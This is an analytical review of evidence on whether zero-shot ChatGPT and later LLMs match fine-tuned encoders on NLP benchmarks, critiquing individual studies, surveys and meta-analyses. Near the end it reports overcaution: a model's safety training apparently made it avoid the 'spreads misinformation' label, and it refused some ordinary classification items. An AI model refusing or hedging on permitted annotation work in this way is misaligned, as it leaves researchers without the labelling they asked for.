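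The comparisons are a little uneven. For models the group could not run, such as PaLM, they used the best result in the original paper, and for ChatGPT they reported the result from the best prompt they found. Both sides therefore had favourable settings, but different people chose them using different methods.

The fine-tuned winner on RTE, PaLM, is itself a very large model, so that row doesn't show whether a small model can beat a prompted one. BoolQ gives some evidence, because Qin and colleagues also list a fine-tuned encoder there, DeBERTa, which scored 90.4% and beat ChatGPT by three points, well outside the margin. On SST-2, the smaller BERT's published 93.5% is almost the same as ChatGPT's June score, although the two were measured on different held-out sentences. This fits the GLUE study's finding that ChatGPT was about level with BERT-base.

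### MuTual and the choice of opponent

Some papers reported that ChatGPT beat fine-tuned models and others that it lost to them. On MuTual, the result depended on which fine-tuned model it was compared with. ChatGPT chose the right reply 76.2% of the time with no training on the task, compared with 69.5% for fine-tuned RoBERTa, 65.7% for fine-tuned BERT and 39.8% for fine-tuned GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. But MDFN and BiDeN, two networks designed for conversations with several turns, scored 92.3% and 93.5%.

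The fine-tuned scores on this one dataset span more than 50 points, and ChatGPT's score falls in the middle. In 2023, ChatGPT was a better choice for this task than a standard encoder fine-tuned in the standard way, but a much worse one than a dialogue-specific design. Kocoń and colleagues mostly compared ChatGPT with the stronger kind of system, the best they could find or rebuild, which is a large part of why ChatGPT lost every comparison in their tables.

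### What the "fine-tuning" row contains

Qin and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the best previous "full-set or few-shot fine-tuning method" on each dataset and concluded that it did worse in most cases. But 13 of the 20 datasets test reasoning, with school arithmetic, commonsense questions and puzzles such as joining the last letters of several words, and on these the scores in the row labelled "Fine-tuning" don't come from fine-tuned models.

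Each arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic figure matches a few-shot score given earlier in the same paper for either Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, or PaLM. For example, the 63.1% on GSM8K is Codex's score with about eight worked solutions placed before each question, and the 99.4% on joining letters is PaLM's. "Few-shot fine-tuning" is a misleading name for putting worked examples in the prompt, since elsewhere the term means changing a model's weights using a handful of labelled examples.

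The reasoning results compare prompted models with each other. ChatGPT without examples beat the best few-shot score on four of the 13 datasets, including GSM8K (78.9% against 63.1%) and a set of harder algebra questions (53.5% against 45.3%). It scored lower on the other nine. The gap was small on one arithmetic set (95.8% against 96.2%) but large on tracking whether a coin is heads up after several flips (65.8% against 100%). These results don't show whether to fine-tune a small model, because the comparison didn't include any small models.

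That leaves seven datasets on which ChatGPT was compared with a fine-tuned model: the four in the table above, a 56-item inference set called CB, one for summarising chats and one for named entity recognition. ChatGPT scored lower than the fine-tuned model on all seven, with the widest gaps in summarising and entity recognition. Its mean relative loss was about 16%, compared with 18% in the study by Kocoń and colleagues after removing repeated rows for the same datasets. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the two collections share only RTE and each mean depends on a few hard tasks. Still, there is no sign that the datasets Kocoń and colleagues chose were unusually hard for ChatGPT, apart from their emphasis on emotion.

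### The largest study

*A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets* (Laskar, Bari and colleagues, 2023) analysed 255,000 ChatGPT responses across 140 tasks, an average of about 1,800 per task. The tasks include question answering, summarisation, translation, code generation, commonsense reasoning, mathematics, and tests of bias and ethical judgement. The group said such evaluations were scarce because free text is hard to score, and they used both programs and people to check ChatGPT's answers.

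Laskar and colleagues compared ChatGPT with fine-tuned versions of T5-11B and PaLM on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and overall it did worse than the best of the fine-tuned models. Separate results on individual SuperGLUE tasks agree. ChatGPT was about four points behind on BoolQ and ten behind on RTE in Qin and colleagues' tests, and nine behind on the word-sense task WiC in those of Kocoń and colleagues. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, Laskar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.3%, close to the 93.7% that Qin and colleagues got on the single sentences of SST-2.

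"A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets" found that ChatGPT could do a wide variety of tasks, some of them impressively, but was still far from solving many challenging ones reliably. ChatGPT could also answer several separate questions in one prompt, an ability the study found mostly in instruction-tuned models.

The study's size shouldn't count for too much here. Collecting many responses makes ChatGPT's scores more precise, but it adds no information about fine-tuned models. Many of the 140 tasks, such as writing code or handling ethical questions, have no obvious small fine-tuned rival. SuperGLUE does have fine-tuned rivals, but the ones in the study were T5-11B and PaLM, so ChatGPT's losses there give no more information about small models than PaLM's win on RTE did.

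### A study that found some wins

Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, tested ChatGPT on 23 datasets covering eight kinds of language task. They first posted their results in February 2023, so like the GLUE study they tested one of the earliest versions. ChatGPT beat earlier zero-shot LLMs on most tasks and fine-tuned models on some. The English part of NusaX, a sentiment dataset built around the languages of Indonesia, gives an idea of where ChatGPT typically fell between the two. It scored 83.24, compared with 61.5 for the best earlier zero-shot model and 92.6 for the best fine-tuned one. ChatGPT therefore closed about 70% of the gap between those models, and its relative loss against the fine-tuned one was 10%.

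Their other findings limit how much those wins show about general ability. Over ten categories of reasoning, ChatGPT was right 63.41% of the time on average, and the group called it an unreliable reasoner. It was better at deduction, where the conclusion follows from the premises, than at induction, where it must infer a general rule from cases. These results contrast with Zhong and colleagues' praise for its "impressive reasoning ability", which they based on the inference scores. Judging whether one sentence follows from another is a narrow kind of reasoning, and a model can do it well but fail at other kinds.

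Bang and colleagues also let users reply to ChatGPT and ask for improvements, which the other broad tests did not. A second round raised its summarisation score by 8% and its translation score by 2% on standard measures of overlap with a reference text. Scoring only a chatbot's first answer therefore leaves out the gains users can get by replying, though a company labelling 100,000 reviews would not reply to each answer.

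### Where the results line up

Three of the groups can be compared directly on RTE, because they ran ChatGPT on the same 277 questions. Their reported percentages convert to 232 correct answers for Zhong and colleagues, 238 for Qin and colleagues and 244 for Kocoń and colleagues. The questions were identical, so the differences must come from the prompts, the version of ChatGPT, the handling of stray answers or the randomness in the model's output. The highest and lowest scores are 4.3 points apart, slightly more than the four-point gap that Kocoń and colleagues measured between ChatGPT and their RTE reference model.

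The groups also found that ChatGPT tended to err by accepting that two texts agreed when they didn't. On RTE, Qin and colleagues found it right on 92.5% of the pairs where the conclusion followed and 78.6% of those where it didn't. In the smaller GLUE sample, the figures were 96% and 80%. Its paraphrase errors follow the same pattern, as do the answers it made up for unanswerable SQuAD questions in the Wrocław study. Qin and colleagues suggested that the human feedback in its training may have favoured factual, affirmative statements, but this is a guess, since they had no access to the training data.

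A model that leans towards "yes" can score higher without understanding more. On BoolQ, ChatGPT beat the related model GPT-3.5 by 87.3% to 84.7%. It did better on questions whose answer is yes (88.9% against 81.1%) but worse on those whose answer is no (84.6% against 90.6%). Judging by these scores, about 62% of the questions have the answer yes. If the two answers were equally common, ChatGPT would have scored 86.8% and GPT-3.5 85.9%, which removes most of ChatGPT's lead. On RTE, ChatGPT still leads GPT-3.5 by about five points after the same correction, so its advantage there was real.

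The studies share some datasets, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent tests would be. Four of the five use RTE, which is part of both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and two use SST-2. Still, some findings hold across different tasks and research groups. Given only an instruction and no examples, the ChatGPT of early and mid 2023 did better than most earlier LLMs prompted the same way. It was roughly as good as the smaller BERT where groups compared the two, and better on conversations. On most tasks it was worse than the strongest fine-tuned system. The size of that gap depended far more on the task than on who ran the test. The three RTE scores are within five points of each other, while in Qin and colleagues' results alone the relative loss ranges from 4% on film-review sentiment to 44% on finding names in news stories.

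## What do the literature reviews of ChatGPT evaluations conclude?

By spring 2023 there were enough papers on ChatGPT for researchers to start reviewing them. Most of these reviews are called surveys, the field's term for reviews of published studies. They agree that ChatGPT trailed fine-tuned models on most established language tasks. This agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because the reviews rely on several of the same tests described above, and most of the reviewers recorded which model did better without calculating by how much.

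### What the reviewers read

Yiheng Liu, Tianle Han and colleagues (2023), in *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future of Large Language Models*, counted, by month and by field, all 194 papers on the preprint server arXiv that mentioned ChatGPT as of 1 April 2023, whether or not they tested it. Their comparison of ChatGPT with other models draws on only four studies, those of Bang, Kocoń, Qin and Zhong and their colleagues. They concluded that zero-shot ChatGPT was about as good as a fine-tuned BERT and worse than the best specialised systems.

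Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GPTEval*, reviewed quantitative evaluations of ChatGPT or GPT-4 on subjects from translation to medical exams. They give no rule for finding or choosing the studies. Their summary table lists 49, of which about 20 compared ChatGPT or GPT-4 with supervised models or the best existing systems. The others measured them against human test-takers, exam answer keys, commercial translation services or other LLMs, or only examined individual cases.

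Ming Liu, Ran Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Real Power of ChatGPT*, also do not say how they chose papers. They sorted recent papers into classification, text generation, sequence labelling (tagging words, as in named entity recognition), information retrieval, parsing, reasoning and multilingual tasks.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice*, wrote a guide for people choosing a model. Much of their evidence is about GPT-3 and PaLM rather than ChatGPT. They count any model below 20 billion parameters as a "fine-tuned model", because few teams can fine-tune anything bigger. T5-11B therefore counts as fine-tuned in their comparison.

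### Conclusions by type of task

| Task | Mao and colleagues | Ming Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Fine-tuned models ahead | ChatGPT and GPT-4 level with supervised models on two of three sets of conversations | Level on film reviews |
| Inference | Below supervised models | Below the best systems | Fine-tuned models ahead on most datasets, level on CB |
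| Named entity recognition | Far below supervised models | Below the best systems | Fine-tuned models score about twice as high |
| Summarisation | Below the best systems on automatic scores | Same, though people often prefer ChatGPT's summaries | Same, though people often prefer LLMs' summaries |
| Translation | Competitive in widely used languages, weak in rarer ones | Same | Slightly behind in widely used languages, far behind in the rarest |
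| Ranking search results | GPT-4 ahead of supervised models, ChatGPT slightly behind | Ahead of the best systems | Fine-tuned models ahead |

The reviewers disagree most about search. Yang and colleagues relied on tests in which an LLM gave each passage a separate probability. In the later work in *GPTEval*, GPT-4 was asked to put passages in order and beat the supervised models on all three datasets. The reviews may not contradict each other, because both the model and the ranking method had changed.

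The reviews also disagree about unfamiliar data, meaning texts unlike those a model trained on. Yang and colleagues recommend LLMs for such data because fine-tuned models adapt poorly to new kinds of text. They cite, among other evidence, a 2023 robustness test by Jindong Wang and colleagues, in which ChatGPT did better than other models on most of the unusual inputs. Mao and colleagues cite the same test as evidence that ChatGPT was still far from perfect. Both readings are fair, since a model can do better than others and still score low. But the advice to prefer an LLM on unfamiliar data doesn't hold for every task. Ming Liu and colleagues describe a test by Song and colleagues in which ChatGPT did much worse than fine-tuned models at discovering new categories of user request when there were many examples or many categories.

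### When to fine-tune

In their guide, Yang and colleagues base the decision mainly on how many labelled examples are available. They recommend zero-shot prompting when there are none. When there are a few, they recommend putting them in the prompt, because a smaller model trained on a handful of examples tends to overfit, learning the quirks of those examples instead of the task. When there are plenty, either approach can work, and the choice depends on the task, the computing budget and constraints such as privacy. They expect the fine-tuned model to do better on traditional tasks with abundant labels and test data that resembles the training data, but they don't say how many labels count as "abundant".

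The best supported conclusion in the reviews is that ChatGPT tends to do worse than models trained on plenty of labelled data but better than models trained on little. Different primary studies found this pattern. *GPTEval* cites a study by Wei and colleagues in which ChatGPT was much worse than fully supervised models at extracting names, relations and events from text, but much better than models given 50 or fewer training examples. Ming Liu and colleagues cite a biomedical comparison by Jahan and colleagues in which ChatGPT clearly lost to two fine-tuned biomedical models overall but beat fine-tuned models on the datasets with little training data.

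### Shared studies and inherited mistakes

The evidence for most of the other conclusions is less independent. The next table shows which of the three ChatGPT reviews discuss each of the five broad tests of ChatGPT covered so far.

| Primary study | Yiheng Liu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Ming Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
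| Kocoń and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Laskar and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

All three reviews include Bang's and Qin's studies. Ming Liu and colleagues list Qin's paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, and cite the two entries separately for reasoning and for summarisation. Mao and colleagues and Ming Liu and colleagues agree that ChatGPT summarised worse than the best specialised systems, but both rely partly on Bang's study, so the second review adds much less evidence than a new experiment would.

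Reviews can also repeat errors from the papers they cover. Mao and colleagues reported that fine-tuning-based methods beat ChatGPT on three of six arithmetic datasets, but the comparison included no fine-tuned models. They had relied on a misleading "Fine-tuning" label in Qin's paper.

Yiheng Liu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT was significantly better at inference than all the BERT-style models. This repeats the overstated claim in Zhong's abstract.

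The reviewers also misread a number from the Wrocław study. ChatGPT's scores there have a standard deviation of 23.3 points, against 16.7 for the specialised systems. This is the spread across the 25 tasks, on which ChatGPT scored from 18.2 (emoji) to 88.1 (RTE). The reviewers took it as a sign that ChatGPT was unstable and "non-deterministic", but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would give the same answer twice. The Wrocław group tested that with repeat runs on SQuAD, which gave similar scores.

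### Counting wins

These reviews mostly describe studies one at a time and then give an overall impression. On text classification, for example, Yiheng Liu and colleagues see "tremendous potential" after describing four studies, though by their description only two of the four compared ChatGPT with a trained classifier. None of the reviews pools effect sizes, which would mean averaging the gap between ChatGPT and the competing model across studies, with more weight on the more precise ones.

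Ming Liu and colleagues come closest to counting ChatGPT's wins and losses. For each application, they gave ChatGPT 1 point for beating the state of the art, 0.5 for matching it and 0 for falling short. Over 20 applications, ChatGPT won 8, tied 2 and lost 10, which looks fairly even.

Several of the wins are wrongly counted. The conversation sentiment row is marked 1, for a win, but the text describes the results as "comparable" on two of three datasets. The rows for passage retrieval, passage re-ranking and regenerating content cite papers that didn't test ChatGPT, mostly because they came out before it did. Counting the sentiment row as a tie and dropping the other three leaves 4 wins, 3 ties and 10 losses.

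Among the remaining wins, ChatGPT beat other zero-shot methods at detecting machine-written text and human crowd workers at paraphrasing. In question answering, it beat other LLMs and retrieval systems. Going by the review's descriptions, none of the eight wins is clearly over a model fine-tuned for the task.

Even if every entry were right, a count of losses would not show how large they were. The Wrocław study counts as 25 losses out of 25, but those losses ranged from 4% to 71%. A user deciding whether to label data needs to know how large a loss to expect.

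Mao and colleagues do measure the size of each gap. They compute

g / b − 1

where g is the GPT model's average score on a task and b is the score of the strongest baseline in the same paper. This is the relative loss with its sign reversed. They then show the values as shades of red and blue in tables, without averaging them or giving their uncertainty. The strongest baseline in one paper may also be weak by the standards of another. Mao and colleagues say so themselves about a study of causal discovery, where the GPT models beat baselines that were no stronger than the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

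### Versions and prompts

The reviews disagree about how updates affect ChatGPT. Ming Liu and colleagues conclude that its performance "degrades with time". Their main evidence is a comparison by Chen and colleagues of the March and June 2023 versions, in which GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more formatting mistakes in code. This is narrow support for a general decline, and Qin's results on film-review sentiment improved by six points over a similar period, from January to June. Mao and colleagues expect later versions to fix flaws that early studies found, and warn that studies of the same task at different dates are not fully comparable. They add that OpenAI could have fixed a flaw by training on the dataset that exposed it, which is one form of contamination.

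I think the warning is right and the decline unproven.

None of the reviewers adjusts scores for the model version or the prompt, so their summaries combine results from different versions and prompts. These differences can matter a lot, as in machine translation. Bang's group found that the best translation systems beat ChatGPT by a large margin. Hendy and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues later used better prompts and found it competitive in widely used languages. *GPTEval* attributes the change to the prompts, but the later studies also tested more language pairs and datasets, so the prompts can't explain all of it.

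### Later reviews with stricter methods

*Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) follows PRISMA, a standard checklist for documenting how reviewers search for and select studies. Sakai and Lam searched five databases and some other sources, found 826 papers, and kept 65 after removing duplicates, reading abstracts and then reading full texts. Unlike the ChatGPT reviews above, their review shows at which stage papers were excluded.

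Sakai and Lam's main finding is that LLMs consistently outperformed traditional machine learning, but this doesn't show whether zero-shot large models beat fine-tuned smaller ones. They count BERT as an LLM, so a fine-tuned BERT and a prompted GPT-4 are in the same group. Of the 65 papers they reviewed, 35 used fine-tuning and 17 used prompting.

Their breakdown by model is a little more useful. They recorded only the best model or models in each paper. For multilabel tasks, where a text can have several labels at once, half of these were BERT variants. For tasks with two possible answers, models such as GPT led with 44%. This would fit the Wrocław result on GoEmotions, where ChatGPT did badly at choosing among 28 emotions. But if a paper tested only one kind of model, that kind counts as the best, so the percentages partly reflect which models researchers chose to test.

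Some reviews compare scores from different studies, which can mislead. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare text processing* (2025) ranks studies of entity recognition by F-measure, another name for the F1 score. BioBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, is among the ten lowest, with 41.3% on one dataset and 68.0% on another. The ranking therefore depends as much on the datasets as on the models.

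*Domain-specific versus general large language models* (2026) includes two results on finding entities in medical texts that are not directly comparable. Four instruction-tuned models scored between 0.178 and 0.228 in F1 on German clinical reports, while BioClinicalBERT, a fine-tuned encoder, scored 0.785 on a different collection of texts. The scoring rules also differed, since the first study checked only the types of entity and the second required exact boundaries. The instruction-tuned models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters. They probably did have serious trouble with the task, because human annotators in the German study agreed with each other at 0.868 on pathology reports and 0.720 on radiology reports, but the size of the gap between them and the fine-tuned encoder is unknown.

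### What pooling has achieved

Meta-analyses, which do pool numbers, exist in neighbouring fields. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (2025) combines 43 studies covering 40,983 cases and finds an average accuracy of 0.80 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.83). The interval is narrow because it describes only the average. The studies themselves differ widely, with an I² (the share of variation between studies that goes beyond sampling chance) of 98.4%.

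The review also reports the variance of the true accuracies between studies, τ² = 0.471. If this is on the log-odds scale, which is usual for proportions, the range for a new study follows from

ln(0.80 / 0.20) ± 1.96 × √0.471 = 1.39 ± 1.35

or 0.04 to 2.73, which converts back to accuracies of about 51% to 94%. A hospital planning to use such a classifier would learn little from the average of 80%.

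*Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (2026) is closer to the subject because it pools tests of chatbots and separates them by model. Across 39 studies, the average was 63.7% correct, and the predicted range for a new study was 30% to 92%. ChatGPT-4 alone averaged 73.0%, so version matters. But I² among the ChatGPT-4 studies was 87.2%, so most of the variation between them had some other cause, such as the questions or the prompts.

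Both meta-analyses pool accuracies, but neither pools the difference in accuracy between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. To do that, reviewers would need studies that tested both models on the same items and reported the model version and the number of training labels.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, found no consensus on when zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting or fine-tuning works best. They cite Vajjala and Shimangaud, who suggested that ChatGPT needs no fine-tuning when a task has few categories, and Bucher and Martini, who found that fine-tuned smaller models beat it on such a task. Thelwall and Yang suspect that the margins are often small and that some methods won by luck in the sample of test items, which may explain why recommendations conflict.

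The largest test set in Vajjala and Shimangaud's study has 2,974 items, which gives a margin of error of at most 1.8 points either way on a score. Chance could easily explain a one-point gap between two models, but not ChatGPT's 27-point deficit on GoEmotions.

Scores can also differ between research groups for reasons other than sampling. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (2025) ran zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned models on the same 12 datasets and compared some of its scores with those of other groups. On medical exam questions, zero-shot GPT-3.5 scored 49.9% in this paper and 44.6% in another group's tests, while GPT-4 scored 71.6% and 74.7% respectively. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was therefore 22 points in this paper and 30 in the other group's tests. A reviewer who compares a prompted model's score from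 one paper with a fine-tuned model's score from another can easily introduce an error of several points.

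## Which text classification tasks still favour a fine-tuned encoder?

In text classification, a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. In studies from 2025 and 2026, fine-tuned encoders still beat most prompted LLMs at spotting disguised hate speech, coding reports of terrorist attacks, sorting web pages by genre and judging how people respond to false claims. Recent LLMs match or beat them on ordinary sentiment and on telling true statements from false ones. The best explanation is that encoders do better when a label's meaning isn't clear from its name and has to be learned from annotators' decisions. This fits much of the evidence, but not all.

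### Sentiment in 2023 and 2024

By May 2023, ChatGPT was close to a fine-tuned model on plain sentiment classification. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with T5-large, a text-to-text model of 770 million parameters, fine-tuned separately on each dataset's full training data. The comparison covered 26 datasets, with at most 500 test texts from each. On the nine sentiment classification datasets, ChatGPT averaged 78.2 and T5 averaged 80.7.

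ChatGPT did worse on seven datasets covering related tasks such as detecting irony, stance and offensive language. The paper reports that it reached 83% of T5's score on these, but the averages in the results table (62.6 for ChatGPT and 73.1 for T5) give 86%. On ten datasets that required structured answers, such as pairing each feature a reviewer mentions with the reviewer's opinion of it, ChatGPT reached only 61% of T5's score.

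The 97% is an average over easy and hard cases. Two pairs of datasets contain the same kind of text and differ mainly in the number of labels:

| Texts | Labels | ChatGPT | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 52.4% | 65.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Film-review sentences | 5 | 48.0% | 56.8% |

ChatGPT presumably interpreted the reviews equally well in both versions. With five labels, it also had to guess the dataset's boundary between "positive" and "very positive", whereas T5 had been trained on thousands of labelled examples that showed it.

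Bucher and Martini (2024) reported much larger gaps in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. They fine-tuned several models of 125 to 435 million parameters and prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. The table gives the accuracy of each. The baseline is the accuracy from always choosing the most common label.

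| Task | Commonest label | Best fine-tuned model | Best of the three LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news about the US economy | 73% | 92% | 87% |
| Tweets for or against Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination | 50% | 94% | 61% |
| Anger in German political texts | 71% | 89% | 20% |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU | 83% | 92% | 38% |

The last three rows are weak evidence about what the LLMs could do. For the Kavanaugh tweets, the prompt asked for the stance "towards the given text" and never mentioned Kavanaugh. An angry tweet about his opponents supports the nomination, but a model that isn't told the target can only go by the tone.

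The anger scores are too low to come from a failure to recognise anger. Random guessing between two labels gives about 50% accuracy, so a model that is wrong 80% to 85% of the time must be telling the classes apart quite well. The most likely cause is that the two labels were swapped in scoring. If so, the LLMs' true accuracy was 80% to 85%, a few points behind the fine-tuned models.

On the EU task, the prompt offered three labels running from "Neutral towards Leave demands" to "Very Pro-Leave demands", but the annotators had labelled how strongly a party criticised the EU. Their middle category covered criticism of EU policies and calls for reform, and contained 2,764 of the 3,349 snippets. A party that complains about fishing quotas but doesn't want to leave belongs in that category, yet the natural answer to the prompt is "neutral". GPT-4's score of 38% therefore reflects the mismatch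 between the prompt and the labels more than difficulty classifying the texts.

The remaining task is economic news, where the best encoders led GPT-4 by five points. Bucher and Martini tested the encoders on only 200 paragraphs, which gives a margin of error of about four points, so the lead was probably real but its size is uncertain.

### What newer LLMs changed

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, tested nine LLMs, up to GPT-5, on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages, using prompts with a short description of each label. For sentiment in parliamentary speeches, they compared the LLMs with an encoder fine-tuned on 13,000 hand-labelled sentences. Only two LLMs did consistently worse than the encoder: GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the model line behind the original ChatGPT, and a 14-billion-parameter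 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On this task, the 2023 result had reversed within two years, even in languages that make up little of an LLM's training text.

The fine-tuned encoders did better than most of the LLMs at identifying genres and topics. The genre task has eight labels, such as "Opinion/Argumentation" and "Promotion", and the topic tasks have 17 labels for news and 22 for parliamentary speeches. Across all 14 test sets, the encoders still had the third-best mean rank of the ten systems (3.2), behind GPT-5 (2.3) and GPT-4o (2.4).

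The genre result deserves some caution because the encoder had its clearest lead on Croatian, Macedonian and Slovenian web pages, where the test sets had only 80 texts per language and their creators had removed harder texts. The English genre set is more realistic because it is a random sample of web pages. On the three English sets together, covering sentiment, genre and parliamentary topics, the encoders' mean rank fell to 4.7.

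Three other studies give exact scores on narrower tasks. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used six datasets. Three contain Chinese hate speech, one in its original form and two disguised with emoji or similar-sounding characters. The tasks in the other three are to judge whether a passage of source code is legal text, whether code is malicious, and whether a statement such as "Beijing is a city in Palau" is true. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) classified incidents from the Global Terrorism Database into nine types of attack. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorted 900 Reddit comments on three false or misleading claims into those that express belief in the claim, those that correct it and the rest.

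| Task | Score | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | F1 | 89.4 | 79.6 (GPT-4o) |
| The same, disguised with emoji | F1 | 84.9 | 75.4 (GPT-4o) |
| The same, disguised with similar sounds | F1 | 84.7 | 74.1 (GPT-4o) |
| Legal text in source code | F1 | 96.0 | 81.7 (Llama 3, 8 billion parameters) |
| Malicious code | F1 | 99.7 | 96.3 (Llama 3, 8 billion) |
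| True and false statements | F1 | 75.8 | 86.2 (Llama 3, 8 billion) |
| Type of terrorist attack | Accuracy | 79.7% | 65.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Replies to misinformation | Macro-F1 | 62 | 50 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

The encoders here are small, mostly 100 to 125 million parameters, and some of the LLMs they were compared with are weak. Zhang and colleagues ran only LLMs of 7 and 8 billion parameters and copied the GPT-4o scores from the study that introduced the hate-speech data. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their makers' faster, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues also tried the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did worse than Haiku with the same prompt. Meher writes that a fine-tuned classifier beats "the most expensive API available", but the comparison included none of the expensive ones. The South Slavic study included two stronger LLMs, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and both ranked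 above the encoders on average.

The ranking of models on conflict data also depends on the measure. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder released in late 2024, on 170,623 incidents from before 2017, and compared it with ConfliBERT, an encoder pretrained on text about armed conflict. On a sample of 2,000 later incidents, ModernBERT beat Gemini 3 Flash on accuracy by 10 points and ConfliBERT beat it by 14. On macro-F1, which gives rare attack types the same weight as common ones, Gemini scored 60.2, ahead of ModernBERT's 58.0 and behind ConfliBERT's 70.8. Gemini was the best of all nine models at recognising hijackings, with an F1 of 77, but the sample has only about ten hijackings, so two or three incidents could change that ranking.

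### Patterns, knowledge and conventions

Zhang and colleagues argue that their results depend on the kind of information a task needs, with encoders doing best when the clues are regular patterns in the text, such as emoji that stand in for insults, and LLMs doing best when a task needs knowledge of the world or a deep grasp of meaning. The published version, in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025, added tasks on which the finding held up, according to the abstract.

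The claim about knowledge is convincing. An encoder can't learn where Beijing is from a few thousand labelled statements, but a model trained on a large part of the web has already learned it. The claim about deep meaning has little support, because none of the six datasets tests it separately. The Reddit task is a reasonable test, since it requires inferring a commenter's attitude from anger, jokes and sarcasm. The encoder scored 12 points higher on this task, and its lead was largest on the most implicit class.

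Both results are what we would expect from annotation conventions, which also partly explain ChatGPT's low scores on GoEmotions. Annotators write some of these conventions in a guide and form others as they settle doubtful cases. A fine-tuned encoder learns them even where they don't fit a label's ordinary meaning, because it receives only the label's position in the list, not its name. A prompted LLM gets the name, perhaps with a line of description, and must rely on what those words usually mean.

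The label "belief" in the Reddit data shows how much this can matter. One of the three claims is that a single billionaire couple owns almost all of California's water, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated false. Suppose someone replies:

"Nobody should get rich off water. Tax them until it hurts."

The annotation guide for this claim defined belief as outrage, anti-billionaire sentiment, political anger and calls to action, so the comment counts as belief even though it doesn't mention who owns the water. A prompted LLM had to choose between "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". Most careful readers would pick the third, which is wrong under the guide. For another claim, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19, the guide counted ridicule and political humour as belief.

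The effect on the score is easy to work out. Imagine 100 comments of each class, with 60 of the belief comments being outrage like the one above and 40 openly repeating the claim. A model that reads every comment perfectly, but by the ordinary meaning of the labels, finds the 40 and puts the 60 under neutral commentary. Its scores are

F1 for belief = 2 × 40 / (40 + 100) = 57%

F1 for other = 2 × 100 / (160 + 100) = 77%

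The model's F1 for corrections is 100% and its macro-F1 is 78%, so it lost 22 points without misreading anything. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on up to 80 comments labelled as belief for each claim, so it could learn that anger at billionaires goes with that label.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 17 on belief, compared with 52 for RoBERTa. Claude's score means it found about 9 of every 100 belief comments if it raised no false alarms, or about 10 if half of its "belief" answers were wrong.

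The encoder scores higher because it is better at reproducing this dataset's categories, and how useful that is depends on whether the user needs those categories. A researcher who wants to know how many people accepted the claim about California's water might prefer the careful reader's answer to RoBERTa's.

### Does the explanation fit the results?

If missing conventions cause the gap, describing them in the prompt should shrink it. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the three generic labels with six specific ones for each claim. For the water claim, "outrage" and "endorse" replaced "spreads misinformation". The scoring program then converted the answers back to the original three classes. The table gives F1 scores for the three commercial LLMs, with the specific-label scores averaged over the three claims.

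| Model | Belief: generic, then specific labels | Other: generic, then specific labels | Macro-F1: generic, then specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34, 55 | 56, 31 | 50, 48 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 32, 57 | 53, 39 | 48, 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17, 55 | 55, 51 | 42, 57 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 52 | 64 | 62 |

All three LLMs caught up with RoBERTa on belief. Sonnet also kept its score on the other classes, and its overall deficit shrank from 20 points to 5. Haiku and Gemini now misclassified too many other comments, so their overall scores barely moved. The new labels may be part of the problem. The scoring counted "scepticism" as "other", although the annotation guide for the water claim placed scepticism that cites credible sources under corrections.

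This result is good evidence for the explanation, with two reservations. Lee and colleagues wrote the specific labels after reading the annotated comments, including those used for scoring, so the labels may suit this sample better than new comments. The new wording also removed an accusation. The paper attributes Sonnet's poor score to safety training that made it reluctant to say that someone "spreads misinformation", and such a model would also find "outrage" easier to choose. Outright refusals can't have mattered much, since Sonnet refused only 5 of 900 comments and an older model answered those.

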